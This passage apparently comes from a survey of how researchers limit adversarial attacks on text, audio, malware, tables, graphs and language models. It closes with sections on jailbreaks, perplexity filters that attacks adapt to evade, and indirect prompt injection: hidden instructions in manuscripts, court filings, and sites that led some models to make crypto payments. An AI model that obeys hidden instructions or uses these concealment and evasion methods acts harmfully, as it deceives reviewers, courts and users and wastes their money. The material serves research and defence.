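The defended model came from Madry and colleagues, whose training method also produced the last model in the table of invariance attacks. With changes of at most 0.3, that last model's answers matched none of the human labels on the relabelled images. Models trained with this defence thus change their answer when someone scribbles in the background but keep it when someone turns the digit into a different one. Enlarging the norm ball to deal with the scribbles would require a model to keep the same answer through even more changes of digit.

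## Text, sound, programs and tables

A pixel's brightness can change by one step in 255 without anyone noticing, and any combination of pixel values is still a picture. But the smallest edit to the wording of a sentence changes a letter, which a reader can see, and one wrong byte can stop a program from running. Researchers who study such inputs have had to look for other limits, most of which concern what the input means or does.

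### Meaning, grammar and plausibility

Morris, Lifland and colleagues argue in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) that text has no clear counterpart to an indistinguishable change, because two different sequences of text never look exactly alike. They build on Gilmer and colleagues' categories to propose four limits for text, which they illustrate with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

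| Limit | Requirement | An edit that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | Few characters differ | "5umm3r's" and several similar misspellings |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unmodified | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

Different attackers face different limits. A student who wants to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar. People who download a pirated document may know it has been altered and not care, as long as they can still follow it. A change that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label, but not always. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

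Morris and colleagues examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. To find synonyms, the attacks represent each word as a list of numbers (an embedding) and compare two words $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. TextFooler accepted a replacement with a similarity of only 0.5. It also compared embeddings of the whole text before and after the change.

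These limits were too loose. People rated whether the edits preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Judges who saw real sentences mixed with TextFooler's could tell which were which 69.2% of the time.

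The team then reran TextFooler's search with stricter limits, which they had set with the help of human ratings. Replacement words needed a similarity of at least 0.9 to the originals, whole texts needed at least 0.98, and the grammar checker rejected any edit that added an error.

| Reviews | Meaning preserved (1 to 5), before | After | Attack success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
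| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences about films) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Judges could still tell altered sentences from unaltered ones slightly better than chance, with 58.8% of their answers correct. Assuming that half the sentences were altered and the judges were unbiased, $d'$ fell from about 1.0 to 0.44.

The requirement that replacement words be close in meaning had the largest effect. Removing it alone raised success from 5.3% to 74.6% on Yelp and from 10.6% to 52.9% on MR. Removing only the limit on whole texts raised success to 22.9% on Yelp and 28.7% on MR. The grammar check added little to the other limits, and removing it raised success only to 5.8% on Yelp and 11.6% on MR.

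The low success rates don't prove that the classifiers are robust. The attack tried only synonyms, and a strict threshold also excludes good replacements whose embeddings differ. Morris and colleagues conclude only that the models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks under these limits, and leave paraphrases as an open question.

Loose limits can also make a new attack look better than an old one. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack. When both had the same limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often (95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits, 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones), although it needed over 40 times as many queries.

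### What readers notice

A larger study supports the finding that synonym attacks often fail with human readers. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about more than 3,000 short reviews, some original and others altered by nine word-replacement attacks. Participants saw each review on its own and judged whether it was positive or negative and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

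Participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.05, close to the value for TextFooler in the earlier study. They labelled 71.9% of the altered texts correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the attacks changed how people understood the other 28.1%, but this overstates the effect, because people also mislabelled 11.2% of the originals. The attacks probably account for about 17 percentage points.

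The results for individual attacks show that keeping the label and avoiding suspicion are separate achievements:

| Text | People gave the correct label | People suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| Altered by FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| Altered by Kuleshov and colleagues' attack | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| Altered by BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Altered by PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |

Readers found BAE's texts less suspicious than those of most other attacks, but labelled them only slightly more accurately than chance. They labelled texts from Kuleshov and colleagues' attack almost as accurately as unaltered texts, but found nearly two-thirds of them suspicious.

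The number of changed words, the text equivalent of an $\ell_0$ norm, was a poor substitute for asking people. Texts with more changes looked more suspicious and less clear, but people were no more likely to give them the wrong label. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear.

Dyrmishi and colleagues may have read participants' answers about grammar the wrong way round. They report that participants suspected texts with grammatical errors less often (44.6%) than texts without them (73.0%), which is hard to believe. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. Misreading the answers would also explain why reported errors became rarer as more words changed, while a grammar checker detected more.

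The study covers only English reviews of up to 50 words. Participants read in the questionnaire that a program might have replaced words, so they were probably more suspicious than ordinary readers would be.

### Characters that display identically

Computers store text as numbered characters, and different sequences of characters can look the same on the screen. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) distinguishes four ways to use this. Look-alike characters, or homoglyphs, come from different alphabets but have the same shape. Invisible characters take up no visible space. Deletion characters remove their neighbours from the display, and direction characters make text appear in a different order from the one stored.

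Boucher and colleagues used such characters in 2021 to fool language models with sentences that look unchanged. As *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains, a language model first divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A character outside this vocabulary can turn a familiar word into an "unknown" token or split it into the wrong parts, even though a reader still sees the same word.

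Morris and colleagues claim that different texts never look alike. This is true when the visible words differ, but different sequences of stored characters can produce exactly the same display. When they do, no reader can see the change, however careful. Few attacks on photographs achieve this. The attack in *Fact-Saboteurs* still limits the number of changes, but this has little to do with concealment, since a hundred invisible characters are as hard to see as one.

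How well the changes are hidden depends on the font and software. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) shows a supposed look-alike for the digit 7 with a clearly different shape, and reports that popular language models recognise many homoglyphs and read them as the ordinary characters. The changes must also reach the target intact. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters for text messages, the messaging app corrupted the direction character before anyone could send it, so the attack used only invisible characters and homoglyphs.

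Security researchers knew about these tricks before applying them to machine-learning models. *Fall of Giants* (2021) mentions a 2018 phishing campaign that hid zero-width characters in malicious web addresses to get past Microsoft's checks. A program can find such characters much more easily than a person can, because it reads the character codes. But it can't simply delete them all, because some writing systems need them.

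### Sounds hidden under louder sounds

In sound, as in images, an attacker can make very small changes to many numbers. A recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements, and a simple limit restricts how loud the added noise may be compared with the recording. In decibels, the relative loudness of a change $\delta$ is

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)=\max_i 20\log_{10}|\delta_i|-\max_i 20\log_{10}|x_i|$$

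At −30 dB, the largest value in the added noise is about 3% of the largest value in the recording. But one number for a whole recording is a crude measure of audibility, because the noise may be inaudible while someone is speaking and obvious in the pause before the next word.

Psychoacoustic masking provides a better limit. A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in pitch and occur at nearly the same time. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard parts of a recording that people are unlikely to hear. To apply it to an attack, divide the recording into short time frames and frequency bands. Let $\theta_x(t,k)$ be the masking threshold, the level below which a listener should not hear an added sound in frame $t$ and band $k$, and let $P_\delta(t,k)$ be the level of the change there. The attacker may then submit

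$$A_{\text{mask}}(x)=\{x+\delta : P_\delta(t,k)\le\theta_x(t,k)\ \text{for all } t,k\}$$

Masking thresholds allow more noise under a loud vowel and almost none in silence. Schönherr and colleagues (2018) and Qin and colleagues (2019) used them to limit the noise in their attacks on speech-recognition systems.

The threshold is a prediction about typical hearing, so only a listening test where people compare both recordings can show whether a change is inaudible. Someone who overhears a hidden voice command usually can't compare it with the original.

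A change hidden under a masking threshold can also be fragile, because compression may remove sounds that people can't hear. A survey table in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner that used the relative-loudness limit. The attack could survive MP3 compression and random noise, but not playback through a loudspeaker.

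### From features to working programs

A malware detector often classifies a list of features computed from a program, such as the permissions an app requests or the web addresses in its code, rather than the program itself. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of feature lists the feature space. The feature mapping $\varphi$ takes a program $z$ to its list of features $x=\varphi(z)$.

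An attack in feature space looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the list seem harmless. Let $s$ be the detector's score, with positive values for malware and negative values for harmless programs, and let $\Omega$ be the set of permitted changes. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta\in\Omega}\ s(x+\delta)$$

For an image, the attacker can save the resulting pixel values as a new picture. For a program, the answer is only a list of features that would fool the detector. There may be no working program with those features, and if there is one, the list doesn't explain how to write it. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define the attack as a search over transformations $T$ of the real program:

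$$\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\ s\big(\varphi(T(z))\big)$$

The transformed program must satisfy four constraints:

- The attacker can use only the available transformations $\mathcal{T}$. For instance, the attacker may be able to add code but not remove any.
- The program must keep its semantics, which here means its behaviour. No general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so the definition relies on a set of tests, and the changed program must give the same result as the original on each one.
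- The program must be plausible to a person who inspects it. This usually requires human judgement.
- The changes must be robust to preprocessing, the automatic steps that clean up an input before the model classifies it. If a step $P$ removes unused code, for example, it must leave the changed program as it is, so that $P(T(z))=T(z)$.

The last condition is stricter than necessary, since an attack can still succeed if preprocessing changes the input slightly. Plausibility is the only one of the four conditions that concerns what a person notices, and it requires the result to resemble ordinary programs, not the original malware. The attacker must preserve what the program does and make the program look real, but may otherwise change it a great deal.

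These constraints make it hard to change one feature at a time. Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each feature it finds, and the attacker wants to add one with a weight of −1.0. The code that provides this feature may need other components, which bring in features with weights of +0.3 and −0.1. The score then falls by only 0.8. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, $\eta$, and write the result as

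$$\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta+\eta$$

Side effects can help or harm the attack, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance for every program.

The framework includes two theorems relating the two spaces. First, an attack on the real program can exist only if an attack exists in feature space, provided that $\Omega$ includes every feature change the attacker can actually produce. Second, an attack in feature space guarantees an attack on the real program if the attacker can produce any change in $\Omega$ by transforming the program. By the first theorem, a proof that no attack exists in feature space would protect real programs too, but only if $\Omega$ is large enough. For example, a proof that covers up to 20 changed features does not rule out an attack that adds 50.

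### Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested these ideas on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware. They attacked DREBIN, a detector that records whether each feature is present, and a hardened version called Sec-SVM, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Their attack adds code from ordinary apps to the malware in places where the added code never runs, so the malware should behave as before.

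Every altered app got past the detector, but this 100% success rate excludes apps that the software failed to modify because of errors. Changing an app usually took less than 100 seconds. The attack had to change more features to fool Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, than to fool DREBIN. But the finished apps were similar in size and other such statistics, so the number of changed features overstated Sec-SVM's security.

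Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, also missed more malware than DREBIN when there was no attack. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN missed 622 (10%) and Sec-SVM missed 1,844 (31%). An attacker would therefore have got about three times as many of these apps past Sec-SVM as past DREBIN without altering them.

The evidence that the altered apps are plausible is weaker. Most had statistics within the range for ordinary apps, and the team confirmed that the apps installed and started. But the argument that they would look real is based on the added code coming from real apps, not on analysts inspecting them.

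### Counting bytes in malware

If people don't look at a program's bytes, a limit on the number of changed bytes needs a justification other than imperceptibility. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, point out that norms may have no practical meaning for programs. For Windows malware, they use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Inserting one byte at the start of a file gives a Levenshtein distance of 1, but it shifts every later byte by one place, so nearly every position in the file could hold a different byte.

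Even a suitable distance measures only how much was edited. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why small changes matter for pictures and text but not for malware. A person decides what a picture shows, but whether a program is malicious depends on what it does. People may also see the picture, while nobody sees most of a file's bytes. Changing 100 bytes inside a hidden comment on a web page is no more obvious than changing ten.

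They still count bytes, because the count shows how hard an attack is and makes defences easier to compare. They study Magika, a model that Gmail uses to identify file types. Gmail sends each attachment to a scanner that specialises in its type, so an attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for something else may avoid the scanner most likely to detect the attack.

When the team ignored whether the altered files still worked, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the 1,130 test files. They then tested seven common formats, changing only the parts of a file that don't affect its function. This restriction made the attack only slightly harder. The attack always succeeded if it could change enough bytes, and 13 were enough for 90% of the files.

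These numbers are tiny compared with a file of several megabytes, but Magika takes only 1,536 bytes of each file as input. Thirteen bytes are about 0.8% of that input, a proportion similar to that in other attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also got one malicious PDF through Gmail to an account they controlled. This was a proof of concept under particular conditions and doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. Gmail has other checks that can stop a file before Magika's classification matters.

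The main experiments assumed that the attacker had an exact copy of the model, which was realistic because Google had published it. When the attacker had only a similar model trained with different randomness, changing ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time, down from about 90%. Training several such models and attacking them together made the attack much stronger again. The team then developed a better defence, against which an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed this defence in Gmail.

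### Tables and the fields an expert checks

In a loan application, a small change to one field may matter more than a large change to another. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, consider an applicant who gives false information to get a loan from a bank that uses a machine-learning model. A loan officer who reviews the application will check income carefully but may not care how many pets the applicant has. Ballet and colleagues therefore give each field $j$ a weight $v_j$ for how likely an expert is to check it, and measure the perceptibility of a change $r$ as

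$$d_v(r)=\|r\odot v\|_p^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists field by field. Suppose that income has a weight of 0.9 and pets a weight of 0.1, with both fields on comparable scales. Changing income by 1 gives a weighted size of 0.9 before squaring, while changing pets by 3 gives only 0.3. The second change is three times larger by an ordinary norm but less likely to attract attention.

This measure reflects the risk that the observer will check a change against the original, as with the number plate. The officer can ask for a payslip to verify income, but the number of pets is much harder to check, so even a large lie about it is fairly safe.

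The attack exploits fields that the model uses but experts ignore. It succeeded nearly 95% of the time on three of four credit datasets and 86% of the time on the fourth. DeepFool, an attack designed for images that looks for the smallest unweighted change, succeeded almost always. The new attack's changes were on average 1.7 times larger than DeepFool's by the unweighted norm but smaller by the weighted one.

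The attack was designed to minimise the weighted score, so a lower score is to be expected. No loan officers took part in the experiment. Ballet and colleagues estimated the weights from how strongly each field correlates with the correct answer across the whole dataset. They acknowledge that other models of an expert's knowledge are possible.

An application must also be coherent. Nobody has an age of −3, and fields often depend on one another. For a loan of $P$ at a monthly interest rate $i$ over $n$ months, the monthly payment is

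$$\frac{P\,i}{1-(1+i)^{-n}}$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month has a monthly payment of about 332 over 36 months, or about 222 over 60. If an attacker changes the term from 36 to 60 months but leaves the payment at 332, both values are ordinary, but they contradict each other. A simple program would detect this even if no person checked.

Limits for tables should therefore include such dependencies as well as each field's range. Ballet and colleagues' attack keeps each number within the range found in the data. But it treats whole numbers as continuous and leaves out categories with no natural order, so its success rates don't measure how many altered applications would pass a check for contradictions.

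### Limits set by a statistical test

For some inputs, researchers use a statistical test to decide whether a change is noticeable. A graph is a set of nodes with links between them, such as scientific papers connected by citations. Nettack, an attack that Zügner and colleagues published in 2018, targets models that classify the nodes. A change counts as unnoticeable only if it keeps the graph's degree distribution, meaning how many nodes have one link, two links and so on, almost the same.

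Nettack assumes that the share of nodes with $k$ links is roughly proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. It then compares two explanations of the original and altered graphs, one in which they share the same $\alpha$ and one in which each has its own. If $\ell_{\text{same}}$ and $\ell_{\text{own}}$ are the highest log-likelihoods under the two explanations, the test statistic is

$$\Lambda=2\,(\ell_{\text{own}}-\ell_{\text{same}})$$

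A large value is evidence that the distribution has changed, so Nettack rejects edits that raise $\Lambda$ above a small threshold.

Critics have since objected that edits which pass as "unnoticeable" can change the meaning of the graph. Suppose a paper cites five physics papers, and the attacker swaps links so that it cites five biology papers instead, while every paper keeps the same number of links. The degree distribution is unchanged and $\Lambda$ is zero, but "physics" may no longer be the correct category, and a model that predicts "biology" might be right. The test also applies only to the graph as a whole, while someone who knows this paper would probably notice the new citations at once.

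A sequence of observations gives the observer more to check. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, study agents, which are programs that repeatedly observe their surroundings and act. The attacker changes what the agent observes. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution of everything the agent would observe and do without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under attack $\nu$. The limit is on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

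$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)=\sum_\tau \rho(\tau)\log\frac{\rho(\tau)}{\rho_\nu(\tau)}\le\varepsilon$$

where $\tau$ is one complete sequence of observations and actions. If the divergence is zero, even the best possible statistical test can only guess whether an attack is taking place. This is a version, for whole sequences, of Fenaux and Kerschbaum's condition that a perfectly hidden attack looks no more adversarial than ordinary inputs do.

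An attack can be completely undetectable in this sense, but the most damaging attack may still leave evidence. In a small example, an agent starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 or state 2 with probability 2/3, and must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker does the most damage by always reporting the wrong state, but the agent then observes state 1 two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. Each round adds an average of about 0.23 to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of an attack, so after 20 independent rounds the evidence would typically favour an attack by about 100 to 1.

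A more careful attacker always misreports state 1 but misreports state 2 only half the time. The agent then observes state 1 with probability

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{3}$$

which is exactly the normal rate. The agent is still wrong two-thirds of the time. Its expected reward falls from 1 to 1/6, compared with 0 under the attacker who always lies. The price of perfect concealment is therefore small in this example, although the attacker replaces one state with the other entirely, which would be a very large change by most distances.

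In longer tasks, each observation must also fit the ones before it. Each picture from a robot's camera might look normal alone, for example, while an object moves between pictures in a physically impossible way. A limit on each picture separately would allow this, so the limit has to cover the whole sequence. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that their attacks were much harder for automated detectors to catch than existing ones, and that a small study with people suggested the same.

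The guarantee covers only what the agent can observe through the channel the attacker controls. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent can't see its true rewards while it is under attack. In the two-state example, an agent that could see them would soon learn that it was choosing the wrong action most of the time. A second sensor that the attacker couldn't tamper with could reveal the true state immediately.

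## Language models: text from users and from third parties

A language model can be attacked by its user or by a third party. A user who wants help that the developer has forbidden writes the whole input. A third party may instead plant instructions in a document or web page that the model will read for someone else. The user has no starting input and usually no person to deceive, but the third party may have both.

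### Requests that users write

Researchers call an input that gets forbidden help out of a model a jailbreak. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, define success with a judge $J$, which returns 1 if a response is unsafe and answers the request. If $f$ is the model and $u$ is the forbidden request in plain words, the attacker looks for an input $x'$ with

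$$J\big(f(x'),\,u\big)=1$$

The plain request $u$ is closer to Lowd and Meek's ideal instance than to a starting input, because the attacker supplies it and nobody compares $x'$ with it. Unlike with an ideal instance, the attacker loses nothing by moving away from $u$ as long as the answer is still useful. The input $x'$ may be very long or read like gibberish, but it must keep the intent of $u$, so the attacker is content-constrained.

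A user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers afterwards. No single message has to show the intent, so the content requirement applies to the whole conversation. The user can also try one wording after another, and repeated attempts help them just as they help an attacker with many starting inputs.

### Harder to define and harder to measure

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of their 2025 paper, explains why nobody has found a norm ball for jailbreaks. In image classification, the correct answer depends on the input, so researchers adopted a norm. But a rule that a model must never explain how to build a bomb applies to every input, so the attacker has no starting input to stay close to. Some attackers can also retrain a model they have downloaded.

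Rando and colleagues call these attackers unbounded, but they concede that some inputs shouldn't count. A user who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing. This is the dog-for-cat problem again, and requiring the answer to give the attacker something useful solves it.

Deciding whether an answer is both useful and harmful is much harder than checking a label. Early studies searched the response for certain phrases, and most now use another language model as the judge. Boreiko and colleagues tested six automatic judges on 2,000 responses that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, without knowing which attack or model had produced them. The judge used in their own experiments matched the human labels 92% of the time but missed 18% of the successful attacks. The weakest judge matched them 77% of the time and missed 52%. A published success rate can therefore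 depend heavily on the choice of judge.

Attacks are also harder to find. Text changes in whole tokens, so gradients don't reliably show which changes will work. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than programs do, so a defence that survives every automated attack may still fail against a patient human attacker. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes many experiments impossible to repeat.

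Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their view. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always going to be messier. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misclassification, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not classify every picture correctly. They reply that the same forbidden knowledge can be expressed in too many ways. A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but say that resistance to the strongest attacks has barely improved.

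Rando and colleagues make their strongest case on measurement. The claim in their paper's full title, that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", goes further than their argument, because an inability to measure progress is not evidence that there is none. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on narrow, formal problems, as researchers once could with norm balls. Boreiko and colleagues had already proposed such a problem. They credit norm balls with significant progress in computer vision, while Rando and colleagues consider even that problem largely unsolved. The CIFAR-10 scores fit both descriptions, since they have risen but remain far below human accuracy.

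### A limit based on ordinary text

Boreiko and colleagues require a jailbreak to look statistically like ordinary text, and they let a program decide whether it does. The program relies on an N-gram model, a table of how often each sequence of $N$ tokens occurs in a large body of text. Theirs counts pairs of neighbouring tokens (bigrams) in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers and computer code. If $C(a)$ is the number of times token $a$ occurs and $C(a,b)$ the number of times $b$ follows it, the estimated probability that $b$ comes next is

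$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{C(a,b)}{C(a)}$$

The team adds 1 to the count of every pair, so a pair that never occurred still gets a small probability. If $a$ occurs ten million times and $b$ never follows it, the estimate is about one in ten million.

Perplexity measures how unlikely a stretch of text is under these estimates. The team computes it for eight tokens at a time, which contain seven pairs:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_8)=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

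Perplexity is the geometric mean of $1/P$. If each token had a 1-in-100 chance of following the one before, the perplexity would be 100. The table shows the perplexity when some of the seven pairs have a 1-in-10-million chance instead.

| Pairs at 1 in 100 | Pairs at 1 in 10 million | Perplexity | Below the limit of 38,276? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | about 2,700 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | about 13,900 | Yes |
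| 3 | 4 | about 72,000 | No |

One out-of-place token in the middle of the stretch spoils the two pairs that include it, which is within the limit. Two such tokens that aren't next to each other spoil four pairs, which exceeds the limit.

The team set the limit of 38,276 using ordinary text. It scored ten million eight-token stretches that it had kept out of the table and chose the value that 99.9% of them stayed below. When it checked the filter on 27,630 everyday prompts from another dataset, about 99.9% passed again. The team used 95 machine-made attack texts to choose among possible measures and lengths, and bigrams over eight tokens separated the attacks best from ordinary text. Longer sequences did worse because so many normal ones never occur in the table.

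The attacker may then submit

$$A_{\text{ppl}}=\{x' : \mathrm{PPL}(s)<38{,}276\ \text{for every eight-token stretch } s \text{ of } x'\}$$

and must still get the forbidden answer. This set doesn't depend on any starting input. It is a computable relative of the non-suspicious limit, with a machine filter in place of the human observer.

Other filters compute perplexity with a language model. Boreiko and colleagues object that such scores can't be compared between models, take longer to compute and come from neural networks, which an attacker may be able to fool. With a table, anyone can look up which pair raised the score and what kind of text that pair usually appears in. When the team did this for one attack on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, they found that pairs typical of the discussion site Reddit appeared far more often than their share of the data would predict.

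Because the filter is a simple table of token pairs, it covers only neighbouring tokens, so a string of common pairs can pass and still make no sense as a sentence. The team reports that bigram perplexity was in practice an upper limit on Llama 2's perplexity, but that comparison left out the attacks that minimise only bigram perplexity, which are the most likely to break the pattern. Passing the filter is therefore weak evidence that a person would find the text normal.

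### What the filter does to attacks

The team tested five published attacks with 300 harmful requests on ten open models from 2023 and 2024. Two of the attacks, PRS and GCG, swap tokens without regard to readability. The others are designed to produce fluent text. The filter reduced the success of the original versions of PRS and GCG to practically zero. The team then adapted every attack to discard candidates the filter would reject.

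| Attack | Designed to be fluent? | Average success without the filter | Average success when adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | No | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | No | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Yes | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Yes | 10% | 10% |

The filter stops the original PRS attack completely, but when the attacker knows about the filter and adapts to it, PRS's success rate falls by only seven percentage points on average. Testing only the original attacks would therefore have overstated the filter's protection. The drop was larger on some models (from 82% to 63% on the smaller Llama 2), and the adapted attacks needed more computation. The attacks designed for fluency did worse than PRS even under the limit that should have favoured them, so a strong attack can evidently be made to look ordinary with little loss of success.

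A stricter limit stops more attacks. In a test with 50 requests, the team lowered the threshold until only 95% of ordinary stretches of text passed, and PRS then rarely succeeded more than 25% of the time on the smaller Llama 2. But such a filter also rejects one ordinary stretch in twenty, which would annoy many users.

The adapted attack succeeded 62% of the time whether the filter used the table or Llama 2's own perplexity, but each attack took about 4.5 times as much computation with Llama 2. Boreiko and colleagues warn that a researcher with a limited budget might mistake this extra computation for robustness, much as obfuscated gradients once misled people who tested image defences.

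What counts as ordinary also depends on the text in the table, which is officially all English. The team translated the harmful requests into twelve languages. The filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals, 29% of the German translations, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish, but none of the Chinese or Korean. A provider would want to refuse these requests anyway, but the filter rejected them for their wording, so it would presumably reject harmless questions in Finnish at least as often.

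### Instructions in material the model reads

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into material that a model reads on someone else's behalf, such as a web page, a document or an image. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) contrasts this with direct injection, where the attacker writes in the prompt itself. A manuscript's author controls the manuscript that a reviewer uploads to a chatbot, but not what the reviewer types.

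This attacker's starting input can vary. A fraudster can build a web page from scratch. An author has one manuscript, which must still work as a manuscript after the change. Someone who comments on another person's site adds to a page that the owner knows and may check.

Unlike in the earlier cases, the correct answer here depends on who wrote each part of the input as well as on its content. A reviewer may legitimately ask a model to list only a paper's strengths, perhaps to balance a harsh first draft. The same words are an attack if the paper's author put them in the manuscript. Security therefore depends on the source of the text, which no measure of distance or fluency can capture because the words may be identical.

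Concealment matters when a person reads the same material as the model. The attacker can often achieve it perfectly, because a program extracts text from the file while a person sees the displayed page. White text on a white background, like the invisible characters described earlier, changes the extracted text but not the visible page. Even a reader who compared the page with the original would see no difference.

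A defender can also exploit the difference between a document's extracted text and its displayed text. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) describes a check that compares the extracted text with the text that character recognition finds in an image of the displayed page, so the defender doesn't need a separate clean copy of the document. The check finds hidden instructions but misses visible ones that nobody reads.

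### Hidden instructions to reviewers

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported hidden instructions in research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. Lin searched for similar wording and found 18 such papers on one preprint server and none on four others. Ten contained only a demand for a positive review. Three contained a detailed outline for the model to follow, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The true number is probably higher, since authors could add the text for peer review and remove it before publishing.

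Human reviewers could have noticed the hidden instructions by selecting the text or opening the file in another program. So could anyone who downloaded the preprints, which is how the practice came to light. Some authors said they had set a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin finds this hard to believe, because an instruction that didn't benefit the author would have caught those reviewers just as well.

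In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the machine-learning conference ICML called such instructions misconduct and compared them to offering a reviewer a bribe. The statement explicitly allowed hidden text meant to detect AI use. The organisers used such text the following year, hiding in every submitted paper an instruction to include two particular phrases in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so any given pair had less than a one-in-ten-billion chance of being chosen.

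The instructions exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. A person checked each review. The organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers they had caught. Agarwal and colleagues say the method is easy to evade and catches mainly people who upload the file and copy the answer, so 1% is a minimum. The result is also unusually good evidence that hidden instructions work outside the laboratory, because real reviewers were using their own choice of models and prompts.

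Some reviewers noticed when NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, did the same in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer sometimes converts papers to another format, which made the hidden text in one of them visible. He couldn't tell from the instruction alone who had written it, assumed the authors had planted it, and at first rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about it online.

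### Courts, websites and job applications

Similar cases have since appeared elsewhere. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes two from courts and a test on a legal research tool. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports on fraudulent websites that the security company Zscaler found.

| Date | Where the instructions were | Who could have noticed | What happened |
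|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A document given to Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers, in a researchers' test | The lawyer who uploads the document | A fake login screen appeared in the chat; the vendor fixed the flaw |
| May 2026 | A filing in a Brazilian labour court | The judge, the other side and the court's own software | The software flagged the text, and the court fined two lawyers about US$16,000 |
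| July and August 2026 | Filings in a Connecticut court | The judge, court staff and the other side | The court made the plaintiff file on paper from then on |
| July 2026 (reported) | A website offering a fake programming library | Developers who visit the site | Four of 26 models made the payment in Zscaler's test |

Accounts of the Connecticut case differ on who found the hidden text. Mondaq credits the judge, who was reading a printout. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* credits a court employee who saw that the spacing didn't match earlier filings. In both accounts, the white text left a visible trace on the page.

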